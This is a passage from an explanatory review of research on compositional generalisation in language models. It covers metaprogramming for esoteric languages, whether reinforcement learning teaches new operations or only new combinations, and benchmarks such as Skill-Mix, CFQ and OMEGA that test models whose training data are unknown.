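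The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck directly and instead wrote a Python program that generated it, a strategy called *metaprogramming*. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python lets the agent name memory cells and reuse code, whereas writing Brainfuck by hand requires it to keep track of every cell's location, and one small change can break the code that follows.

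Opus solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with metaprogramming but 27 when it was prohibited, and GPT-5.4's total fell from 79 to 29. JavaScript worked almost as well as Python for both agents, so Python itself was not essential. Even without metaprogramming, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems, compared with 2.5% in the other study, where it had only the documentation. The two studies differ in several ways, but being able to test and correct programs probably accounts for much of this difference.

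Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt described the strategy in words. Another also supplied a small library of Python functions for generating code, which contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
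| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In Brainfuck, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently needed working functions, such as ones for arithmetic and printing numbers, in addition to knowing the strategy. The library supplied these functions in Python, which the agents already knew, and they could then combine them. Haiku had the same functions and still failed, so a tool can replace a missing operation only for a model that can build it into a solution.

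### How finely to divide a task

These experiments may not have involved a missing operation, depending on what counts as one. If each of Brainfuck's eight symbols is an operation, a model that knows all eight isn't missing any, and it fails because it doesn't combine them correctly. But if printing a number in Brainfuck counts as a single operation, the model may well lack it. The same question applies to parity tasks, each of which is one large operation for a model that answers directly but a sequence of small ones for a model that writes out the steps.

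The main objection to explaining failures by missing operations is that no result would count against the explanation. Almost any new operation is a combination of smaller ones, so defenders of the explanation can attribute any failure to a missing operation and any success to the model combining operations it had already learned.

The digit operations A, B and C can produce only 40 different tables, however often they are combined. In each table, raising the input by one always changes the output by the same amount, counting only last digits. J is not one of these tables, because its output rises by 3 between inputs 0 and 1 but by 4 between inputs 1 and 2. J is therefore a new operation for a model that knows only A, B and C.

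If the model also knows D, the arbitrary table from the example with hidden digits, then A and D alone are enough to build all 3,628,800 one-to-one tables, including J. (The proof uses a theorem by Camille Jordan about rearrangements like D followed by seven A's, which moves seven digits round in one cycle and leaves the other three in place.) Without a limit on the number of steps, then, no one-to-one table would count as missing. But there are only about 2.1 million sequences of up to 20 steps, so at least 1.5 million tables need 21 or more.

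Even a short sequence of known operations helps only if the model knows which sequence to use. The model cannot tell from the name "J" that J can be built from A and D, or how. The objection makes the distinction between new operations and new combinations less clear, but without a definition or solved examples, a model that could compute J in principle would still have to guess.

### Making the claim testable

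To avoid the circularity, researchers can list the known operations before they test a model, along with the inputs and outputs each one allows and the maximum number of steps in a combination. A computer can then check whether a supposedly new operation can be built from the known ones within that limit. The same precaution matters when researchers withhold an operation during reinforcement learning, because the model may be able to rebuild it from the operations it kept.

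*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* proposes a score for how new a task is. The score is the number of letters that are new in their position, plus the number of operations that never occurred in training, plus a fixed amount if the sequence of operations is new. Counting these separately is useful, but the score does not depend on whether a known operation is in a new position. The omitted parity tasks with bit 5 in second place would therefore get the same score as those with bits 4 and 6 together, although the model failed on the first group and did well on the second. The paper also derives an exponential fall in accuracy as the score rises, but the derivation assumes that each new element independently lowers the chance of success.

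To test whether an operation is new to a particular model, researchers could define K as A followed by C and compare the model's accuracy on (K, B, J) with its accuracy on (A, C, B, J). If the two accuracies are about equal, the definition has supplied everything the model lacked. If the model does well only on the second task, it has trouble using the definition, even though it can carry out every step.

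When an operation is a random table that cannot be built from known operations within the limit, the best expected accuracy can be calculated exactly. If the prompt says that the table is one-to-one and shows k of its ten entries, a learner that uses this information perfectly will know those k entries and, on average, guess one more correctly. Its expected accuracy over all ten digits is therefore (k + 1)/10, which is 10% with no entries, 60% with five and 100% with nine. A model whose average score over many random tables is clearly higher must have information from somewhere else, and one whose average is lower is not making full use of the prompt. Researchers could then put the same operation in the middle of a three-step task. If a model reads the table correctly when the operation stands alone but not when it is in the middle, the model can apply the operation but fails to compose it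 with others.

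## Whether reinforcement learning adds operations or only combinations

After a language model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model imitates solutions it is given. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts problems itself, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker doesn't provide solutions, so RL can strengthen only what the model already produces sometimes. RL might therefore teach a model new combinations of operations it already knows, but never a new operation.

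### What a reward can strengthen

A common RL method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a formula for what happens when some attempts succeed. Suppose a useful step appears in a share p of a model's attempts, which succeed with probability a if they contain the step and b if they don't. Among the successful attempts, the step's share is higher by

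p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A step is *reachable* if the model sometimes takes it. Suppose a model takes a step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of attempts with the step and 20% of attempts without it. The step then appears in 25% of successful attempts, so rewarding these makes it more common. With the same success rates, a step that appears in one attempt in a million appears in about three successful attempts in a million, but a training run may never come across it. If the model never takes the step, there is no increase.

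RL can teach a model almost any operation on single digits, because random guesses are right often enough to learn from. Suppose a model has learned the other nine operations but not J, and guesses a digit whenever J comes last. One guess in ten is right, so a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 81% of the time. The checker shows which guesses are right, so RL can teach the model J's whole table even though no text ever contained it. But if J turned one ten-letter string into another, random letters would be right about once in 141 trillion attempts. The model would need a better guess, such as reversing the string, which it may have learned to do elsewhere.

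### What the base model can do with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL-trained models can solve problems that their *base models*, the same models before RL, cannot. A single attempt is a poor test because a base model may solve a problem only occasionally, so the researchers measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

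Researchers compared base and RL-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on six mathematics benchmarks. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images.

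A model can fall behind in this way if RL makes it more reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while its RL-trained version always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model solves 80% and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves 99.9%, while the RL-trained model still solves 80%.

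A model may also guess the right number when it has hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved. At least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six in the much harder AIME 2024 competition, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing therefore explains few of the base model's successes on these questions.

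Yue and colleagues conclude that RL helps a model more efficiently find solutions that the base model could already produce. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did extend what models could solve. This fits the mechanism, because imitation can supply steps that a model would never have tried. They limit their conclusion to current RL methods and suggest that longer training or better exploration might change the result. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks have no list of operations, so the results cannot show whether RL added any new combinations.

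In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu found a similar pattern on tests of compositional generalisation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on SCAN, COGS and two benchmarks in which models translate questions into formal queries. RL from scratch was unstable because correct outputs were too rare, so they began with SFT. RL then improved accuracy on every benchmark, usually by a few percentage points. The table gives percentage accuracy on SCAN commands that need longer outputs and on the hardest version of CFQ, one of the query benchmarks.

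| Training | SCAN, one attempt | SCAN, ten attempts | CFQ, one attempt | CFQ, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0 | 23.8 | 77.9 | 83.3 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 18.6 | 23.8 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| RL, partial credit | 23.9 | 24.4 | 83.4 | 83.6 |

When answers earned partial credit for correct parts and correct structure, the RL-trained models did about as well in one attempt as the fine-tuned models did in ten. RL mostly made correct answers more likely and added few problems to those the model could already solve. Fu and Liu also found that the fine-tuned models' wrong answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in training. RL apparently weakened the tendency to copy familiar fragments, which had kept some correct answers from ranking first.

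### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, arguing that RL can teach a model a new skill by combining old ones. They first trained models on single string functions, then used RL to train them to nest those functions. The published data sets contain 118,000 examples for the first stage, 500,000 RL problems for each of the first two levels of nesting, and about 2,000 test problems at level 8.

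Yuan and colleagues report that after a model learned through RL to compose functions in one kind of task, it could also compose skills in another, as long as it already knew the second task's basic skills. RL had included no composed problems of the second kind. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not produce this transfer. If RL had only made particular solutions more likely, there would be little reason to expect it.

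In a comment posted with the paper, they also reply to the claim that RL only reranks answers the model could already give. With more attempts, the gap between the models may shrink on easy problems but widens sharply on difficult ones.

Both sets of results can be right. Suppose a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a two-step problem once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn from. If RL on two-step problems raises accuracy per step to 95%, the chance of solving an eight-step problem rises from one in 100 million to about 66%. The base model already had every operation, but no realistic number of attempts would let it catch up on eight-step problems. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so anyone claiming that RL goes "beyond the base model" has to state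 the number of attempts.

This calculation also shows why training on short problems before long ones could help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, or ordered sequence of training problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

RL does not always teach a model to compose operations it already knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with problems that chained together smaller calculations in a finite field. RL on chains of three to five calculations brought large improvements when SFT had included two-part chains, but none when SFT had covered only the separate calculations. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Reachability might explain the difference, because Yuan and colleagues' RL data included the shallowest nesting, whereas a model that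 has never composed anything may almost never complete a three-part chain.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined which combinations RL teaches using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of new shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, unbalanced ones. Trees that branch to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)), remained harder than other trees of the same depth. One possible reason is that a model writing such an expression from left to right must choose *a* before it has worked out the rest.

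*Composition-RL* (2026) provides evidence from larger models. It joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. The table compares RL on the original problems with RL that included pairs of joined problems. The test used chains of three joined problems, and the figures are average accuracies over eight attempts.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Original problems | With joined pairs |
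|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs improved performance on chains of three at every size. The comparison does not show whether the other models could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

### Separating operations from routes

To explain what RL adds to SFT, Kong and colleagues distinguish *skills*, which correspond to operations, from *routing mechanisms*, which select the earlier results an operation receives. In the digit tasks, each operation receives the previous result. In another task, the third step could take only the first result, or the first and second results joined.

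They argue that SFT supplies both kinds of part but can leave them entangled. For example, to solve 2(x + 3) = 14, one can start by dividing by 2 or by expanding the brackets. If every demonstration divides first, the data look the same whether or not expanding first is allowed. More generally, Kong and colleagues prove that demonstrations give a learner no information about valid solutions they leave out. Suppose the solutions shown make up a share s of all valid ones, weighted by probability. If a learner assumes there are no others, its distribution differs from the true one by a total of 2(1 − s), on a scale from 0 to 2.

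Under this *hidden-support* result, the learner can still get answers right, since always dividing first solves the equation. Unseen solutions matter when they contain the evidence the learner needs to separate one part from another. RL can provide that evidence if the model sometimes expands the brackets and the checker accepts the answer. The formula for useful steps shows when such attempts will become more common.

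A second theorem concerns new combinations. It requires, roughly, that every connection between parts in the new task occurred somewhere in training. Such an occurrence is called a *local witness*. The training tasks (A, B, D) and (C, B, J) provide witnesses for (A, B, J), because one has B after A and the other has J after B. If J never came directly after B in training, the theorem would give no guarantee, even though the task might lie inside the span. The guarantee also assumes the learner has recovered the parts correctly. Like the earlier results on modules, the theorem gives only sufficient conditions.

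The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, 24 string functions from Yuan and colleagues, and ten routing mechanisms. Prompts named the functions without defining them, and the model earned a reward only if its final string was exactly correct. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers dropped problems that it solved on every attempt or on none, since these provide no useful comparison.

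In the first experiment, both SFT and RL used only three-step tasks. The model nevertheless learned to apply single functions, and RL raised its accuracy on them by 43.7 percentage points over SFT alone. RL also raised accuracy by an average of 40.3 points on unseen combinations of two to eight steps, but by much less on combinations from the training data.

Kong and colleagues then compared two kinds of RL, starting from the same fine-tuned model and using 300 training steps for each. On unseen four-step tasks, accuracy was:

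- 4.8% after SFT alone;
- 14.8% after RL on single operations;
- 42.6% after RL on three-step tasks.

These large differences do not refute Yue and colleagues. If the fine-tuned model had a 4.8% chance on every four-step task, it would solve about 54% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Some tasks are harder than others, so the real figure would probably be lower. Only a test with many attempts per task could show whether RL made new tasks solvable or made rare successes common.

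### Removing a third of the operations

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues chose eight of the 24 operations and removed every task that used any of them from the RL data. The model had already learned all 24 during SFT, so the experiment tested the effect of leaving known operations out of RL. Accuracy on tasks with the eight operations was lower than when RL had included them.

They then tried adding the missing operations back in different ways. Isolated examples recovered part of the loss but did not help much with longer tasks. Examples that combined the missing operations with others recovered much more. Adding the isolated examples to the SFT data instead made almost no difference. The order of the results stayed the same when RL continued for 1,000 steps.

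Results for routing mechanisms were similar. Removing a mechanism from the RL data lowered accuracy on new tasks that needed it, and adding back short tasks that used it largely restored performance. Short tasks worked better than longer ones, perhaps because the mechanism's effect was clearer in them.

The overlap between the two training stages also mattered. The model did best on new tasks when SFT and RL used entirely different combinations, and worst when SFT had already included all the RL combinations. Kong and colleagues recommend using SFT to introduce every operation in composed tasks, then using RL to explore new combinations. This advice is based on one 8-billion-parameter model and a family of string tasks. They also compared two Qwen3 4B models' solutions to 643 mathematics problems, and found that the RL-trained model used more varied short sequences of skills. But that model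 was also trained to reason at length, and longer solutions could contain more varied sequences simply because they are longer.

### Practising parts or whole tasks

Short tasks are easier to write and check, so it would be convenient if RL on single operations were enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this on three levels of composition:

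1. a chain that repeats one operation, such as inserting items into a list;
2. a chain that mixes operations, such as inserting and deleting;
3. a task that splits into separate calculations and later merges their results.

The first two levels used five data structures, including lists and trees. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. For the third level, the model had to divide a list into smaller and smaller parts, calculate a summary of each part and merge the summaries.

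He and colleagues used RL to train two versions of their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one on single operations and the other on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. The training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. RL on single operations improved those operations but helped little with composed tasks, whereas RL on composed tasks improved both. They found the same asymmetry when they tested a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model on mixed chains.

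A composed task contains several operations, so the second version, which was trained on composed tasks, also got more practice per problem. This could explain part of its advantage, but probably not at the third level, where all the models were nearly perfect on single operations. At that level, the accuracy of the model trained only on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on composed tasks as problem size increased. The second version did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply on larger problems.

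He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the probability of failure. Let ε be the model's average error rate on single operations, and let T be the number of steps in the composed task. Then

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

where C is the *coverage factor*. To find it, take each situation that can arise in the composed task, meaning an operation together with its input. Divide the expected number of times it arises by its share of the single-operation training data, and take the largest result. C is always at least T, because a task with T steps visits T situations. With ten steps, an error rate of 1% and perfectly matched training data, the bound is 10%. But if one situation arises once in every composed task and makes up only 2% of the training data, C is at least 50 and the bound rises to at least 50%.

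Errors therefore accumulate as in any long chain, and mismatched training data can make this worse. In an extreme case, a model inserting the numbers 1 to T into a list makes a mistake only on the last insertion. Its average error rate on single insertions is 1/T, but it always fails the full task. At the third level, several operations may be ready at once, and the model has to choose between them. Training on single operations never includes this choice, so low error on them gives no guarantee about the full task.

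Transfer in the other direction, from whole tasks to single operations, is easier to bound. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the answer, a model that usually completes the whole task must usually get the first step right. It will then do well on single operations that resemble those first steps. Neither argument depends on RL, so both would also apply to SFT. The first bound is only an upper limit on failure, so a large value doesn't mean that a model will fail.

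He and colleagues compared SFT and RL directly on mixed chains. SFT did well on the chain sizes used in training, but its performance dropped sharply on larger ones, while RL's performance fell less. The SFT demonstrations came from fixed templates, so more varied ones might have reduced the difference.

A small pilot study applied the approach to tool use, with 300 training examples for each version and 300 test examples. Training on requests that needed one function call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on multi-call requests helped with both. But the calls within a request could be independent, as when a user asks for the weather in several cities. A model may therefore have learned to write several calls without learning to use the result of one call in the next.

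Both studies found that practice with composed tasks is more useful than practice with single operations, and that it largely teaches the single operations too. *Composition-RL* supports the first point with larger models and ordinary problems.

### Operations the model never learned

Kong and colleagues also tested what happens when SFT leaves operations out and RL includes them. SFT covered all 24 operations for one model and only 20 for the other. RL then used all 24 for both. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations.

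| Operations in SFT | Two steps, after SFT | Two steps, after RL | Three steps, after SFT | Three steps, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 20 of 24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

RL helped both models but did not make up for the omission. On three-step tasks, the second model scored about two thirds as high as the first, both before and after RL. This would be expected if the missing operations were hard to discover by guessing, since the prompts gave only their names. The scores combine tasks that used the four missing operations with tasks that didn't, so they cannot show whether RL taught the model any of those operations.

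RL also brought only modest gains in tests with other unfamiliar operations. After RL on ordinary search trees, He and colleagues tested their model on KD-trees, which require splitting points along different dimensions. They also replaced graphs of points on a line with graphs based on distances in a plane, and reworded some tasks as booking medical appointments or travelling between planets. For the KD-trees and the graphs in a plane, training directly on the new task helped much more, so the model could learn these tasks from suitable examples. RL on composed tasks was still useful when the test trees were more lopsided than in training, or the graphs had fewer connections, because the operations had not changed.

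The mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* gives similar results. RL often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Joint training helped with combinations only when the skills were closely related and the model had trained on them enough. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy.

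None of these experiments settles whether RL can find a procedure that the base model would almost never produce. The controlled studies by Kong and colleagues and He and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion weights, mostly on artificial tasks. The length of training also matters. In He and colleagues' main experiments, each run had 30 training steps of 128 problems, with five attempts per problem, or 19,200 attempts in total. If a useful step in a solution appeared once in a million attempts, such a run would have about a 2% chance of including it. A run with 100 million attempts would include it about 100 times, and RL could then begin to make it more common.

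## Testing large models whose training data are unknown

To tell whether a task lies outside a model's span, researchers need to know which operations occurred in training and in which positions. They have this information for small models that they train themselves, but for most leading language models only the developer has it. If such a model answers (A, B, J) correctly, its training text may have contained that exact task, J in other tasks, or nothing about J. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may not have learned J, or may have learned it but applied it incorrectly.

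Secrecy about training data also weakens ordinary benchmarks, as Yu, Kaur and colleagues point out in *Skill-Mix* (2023). Questions from exams and textbooks may already be in the training text. Developers can also train a model on questions that closely resemble a benchmark, which Yu and colleagues call "cramming for the leaderboard". This raises the model's score without making it better at anything else.

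### Ways round the missing data

Researchers can write test questions after a model's training ends, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Yu and colleagues cite work that found anomalies in GPT-4's performance on exam questions written after its release. But a new question may need only operations that appeared in the training data, and very similar questions may have circulated for years.

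Researchers can go further by inventing the rules as well as the questions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end and send the robot to different places. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and the researchers wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen programs in this language. Of the four models they tested, only GPT-5 had any real success on the medium puzzles, and none solved the hard ones.

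Sun and colleagues created all the Manufactoria data, so they also knew exactly how much practice a model had with the language. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning that gave partial credit at first. The notation was certainly new to the model, but the operations may not have been, because solving the puzzles resembles designing finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science. Sun and colleagues argue, however, that the language has so few commands that programmers must use unusual strategies.

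Another option is to disguise a familiar task. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an online essay from 2024, discusses puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Language models did badly on them, and almost always failed when researchers changed the words. Its author objects that the disguise made the puzzles harder in other ways. In one version, an object could "feast" another object, and a second version used random strings that people could hardly have followed either. OpenAI's o1-preview later did much better on both the plain and disguised puzzles, and the author then became more confident that language models are capable of general reasoning.

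Some developers publish their training data, so outsiders can search the data for examples of a task or an operation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one family of models whose training data are public. Finding an example shows that the training data included the task or operation, but failing to find one does little to show that it was absent.

### Measuring how far the combinations differ

When a training set is available, researchers can measure how much the combinations in the test set differ from those in the training set. Daniel Keysers and colleagues did this for CFQ, the benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. They called the basic elements of a question *atoms* and combinations of them *compounds*, then chose training and test sets so that each atom was about equally common in both but the compounds differed as much as possible.

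Let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The measure is

divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 when the training and test sets contain the same items in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no items in common. In the earlier example with hidden digits, training on (A, C) and (B, D) and testing on (A, D) and (B, C) gives an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1.

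Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the lower value, the divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs. Suppose two compounds are equally common in the test set, but one makes up 1% of the training set and the other 99%. With α at 0.1, the divergence is 0.13, and it rises to 0.46 if the rare compound is removed from training. With α at 0.5, the same change raises it only from 0.23 to 0.29.

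The networks Keysers and colleagues trained scored over 95% on a random split of the data, but averaged under 20% when compound divergence was as high as possible. For a pretrained language model, the compound divergence calculation covers only the fine-tuning data. The models Fu and Liu fine-tuned scored about 80% on the hardest version of CFQ, but they may have learned some of the missing compounds in pretraining.

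### More combinations than any text contains

Yu and colleagues test models without knowing their training data by drawing tasks from so many combinations that few can have occurred before. Their test, Skill-Mix, uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model receives one random topic and k random skills, with a definition and an example of each skill. It must write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that show all the skills. Five skills can be chosen from 101 in about 79 million ways, which gives 7.9 billion possible tasks across the 100 topics.

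In a task that combined duelling with a metaphor, everyday physics and two other skills, GPT-4 had a duellist call victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The researchers tried six four-skill tasks themselves and took over seven minutes per task on average.

Another language model grades the text, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The model being tested writes three texts for each task, and the grader marks each text three times. The table shows how often at least one of the three texts received full marks from GPT-4. The stricter version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the text mentions it by name.

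| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Scores depend heavily on the grader. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded its own texts, it gave full marks on 47% of the three-skill tasks, compared with 2% when GPT-4 graded them. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader. Human grading was not a clear standard either, since in a small trial five researchers differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

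Some models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard, including Falcon-180B-Chat, did worse than it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that these models were trained specifically to do well on the leaderboard. To make this harder to do for Skill-Mix, they published only ten of its skills and ten of its topics.

### How many of the combinations were new?

To estimate how often a combination had already occurred, Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a large public collection of text, in place of GPT-4's secret training data. Let pₛ be the average frequency of a skill, pₜ the average frequency of a topic and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of earlier texts for each combination is at most

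pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

After removing the common skills, they estimated that pₛ is at most 0.0144, pₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. These limits give about 4.7 earlier texts for each combination of four skills, 0.07 for five and 0.001 for six.

So at most 7% of the five-skill combinations had occurred before. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% in the stricter version. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had occurred before, over 40% of its successes would be on new combinations. With six skills, almost all of them would be. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond the behaviour of a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a model that only repeats patterns from its training text.

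The estimate for five skills leaves little room for error. It assumes that skills occur independently, but a writer who uses one rhetorical device may well use another, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. If five skills occur together twice as often as independence predicts, or if GPT-4's training text was twice as large as estimated, the calculation no longer shows that any of the successes were new. The six-skill result could withstand an error of up to about 80-fold.

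But the six-skill result probably depends on very few successes. The researchers ran 100 combinations for each number of skills, and only about a third of random six-skill combinations contain none of the 17 common skills. If they got the result by removing combinations with common skills from the original 100, a score of 8% would mean two or three successes.

Even if the estimates are right, Skill-Mix tests new combinations of skills, not new operations. Every skill has an entry or a listing on Wikipedia, and the prompt also defines it. Unlike the operations in a digit task, the skills don't have to build on each other's results. They only have to fit into the same few sentences, so a model could do well on Skill-Mix and still fail at long chains of dependent steps.

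### Learning to combine skills from examples

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, asked whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from texts that use only a few at a time. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of 48 other skills, from areas such as logic and common sense, which had appeared in fine-tuning only on their own.

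The table shows how often LLaMA-2 received full marks on the 48 skills.

| Skills in each fine-tuning text | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Mistral improved more, from 1% to 26% with four skills and from 1% to 13% with five. Practice with single skills did little to help LLaMA-2 combine three or more, which fits the later results on reinforcement learning with single operations. Training texts that combined more skills also helped more. Training on about 8,000 texts, of which roughly 2,000 combined three skills, raised LLaMA-2's score on four-skill tasks drawn from the full list to 11%, while training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills left it at 1%.

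The pretraining data of both models are unknown, so the models may already have seen some of the test combinations. But that exposure would be the same before and after fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues knew exactly which texts they had added. The improvement must therefore come from those texts. Zhao and colleagues interpret the improvement as a "meta-skill" of combining skills in general.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured models that had learned its style. When Claude 3 Opus graded the results instead, fine-tuning still raised LLaMA-2's score on three-skill tasks from the full list from 7% to 57%. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost. They also note that the held-out skills are closely related to the training skills.

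*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) emphasises that a model learning from examples in the prompt, instead of through fine-tuning, has to recognise that a task is composed of basic skills and match each skill to the right step.

### OMEGA's three kinds of mathematical generalisation

Mathematics problems have exact answers, whereas a grader has to judge whether a text shows a skill. *OMEGA* generates problems from 40 templates and computes the solutions with a program. Its three types of problem take their names from Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *Exploratory* problems are larger versions of those the model was trained on, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve sides instead of eight. *Compositional* problems combine skills the model practised separately, and *transformative* problems need a new strategy.

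For a transformative test, suppose a model is trained to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. It is then tested on counting the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Here it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

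| Type | Example | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory | Geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional | Various pairs of skills | up to about +70 | usually small, at best +15 |
| Transformative | Rank of a matrix | +56 | −30 |

Exploratory gains disappeared as problems became harder. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training included problems just one level easier. In the matrix test, the model had solved 70% of the new problems before training, so practice with one method apparently made it less likely to use another that it already had.

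Some compositional failures may have simpler causes. Performance on one of the separate skills, matching patterns of letters, reached only 22% after training, and a model cannot reliably combine a skill it has hardly learned with others.

OMEGA also includes problems that a model cannot solve by applying one trained method after another. In one test, a model trained to find the greatest common divisors of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Both polynomials are divisible by x² + 1, but this factor has no real roots, so comparing the polynomials' real roots (1 for the first, 2 and −2 for the second) wrongly suggests that they share no factor. The problem is a new combination of known operations if factorising polynomials counts as one of them, but it needs something further if the known operation is only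 finding real roots.

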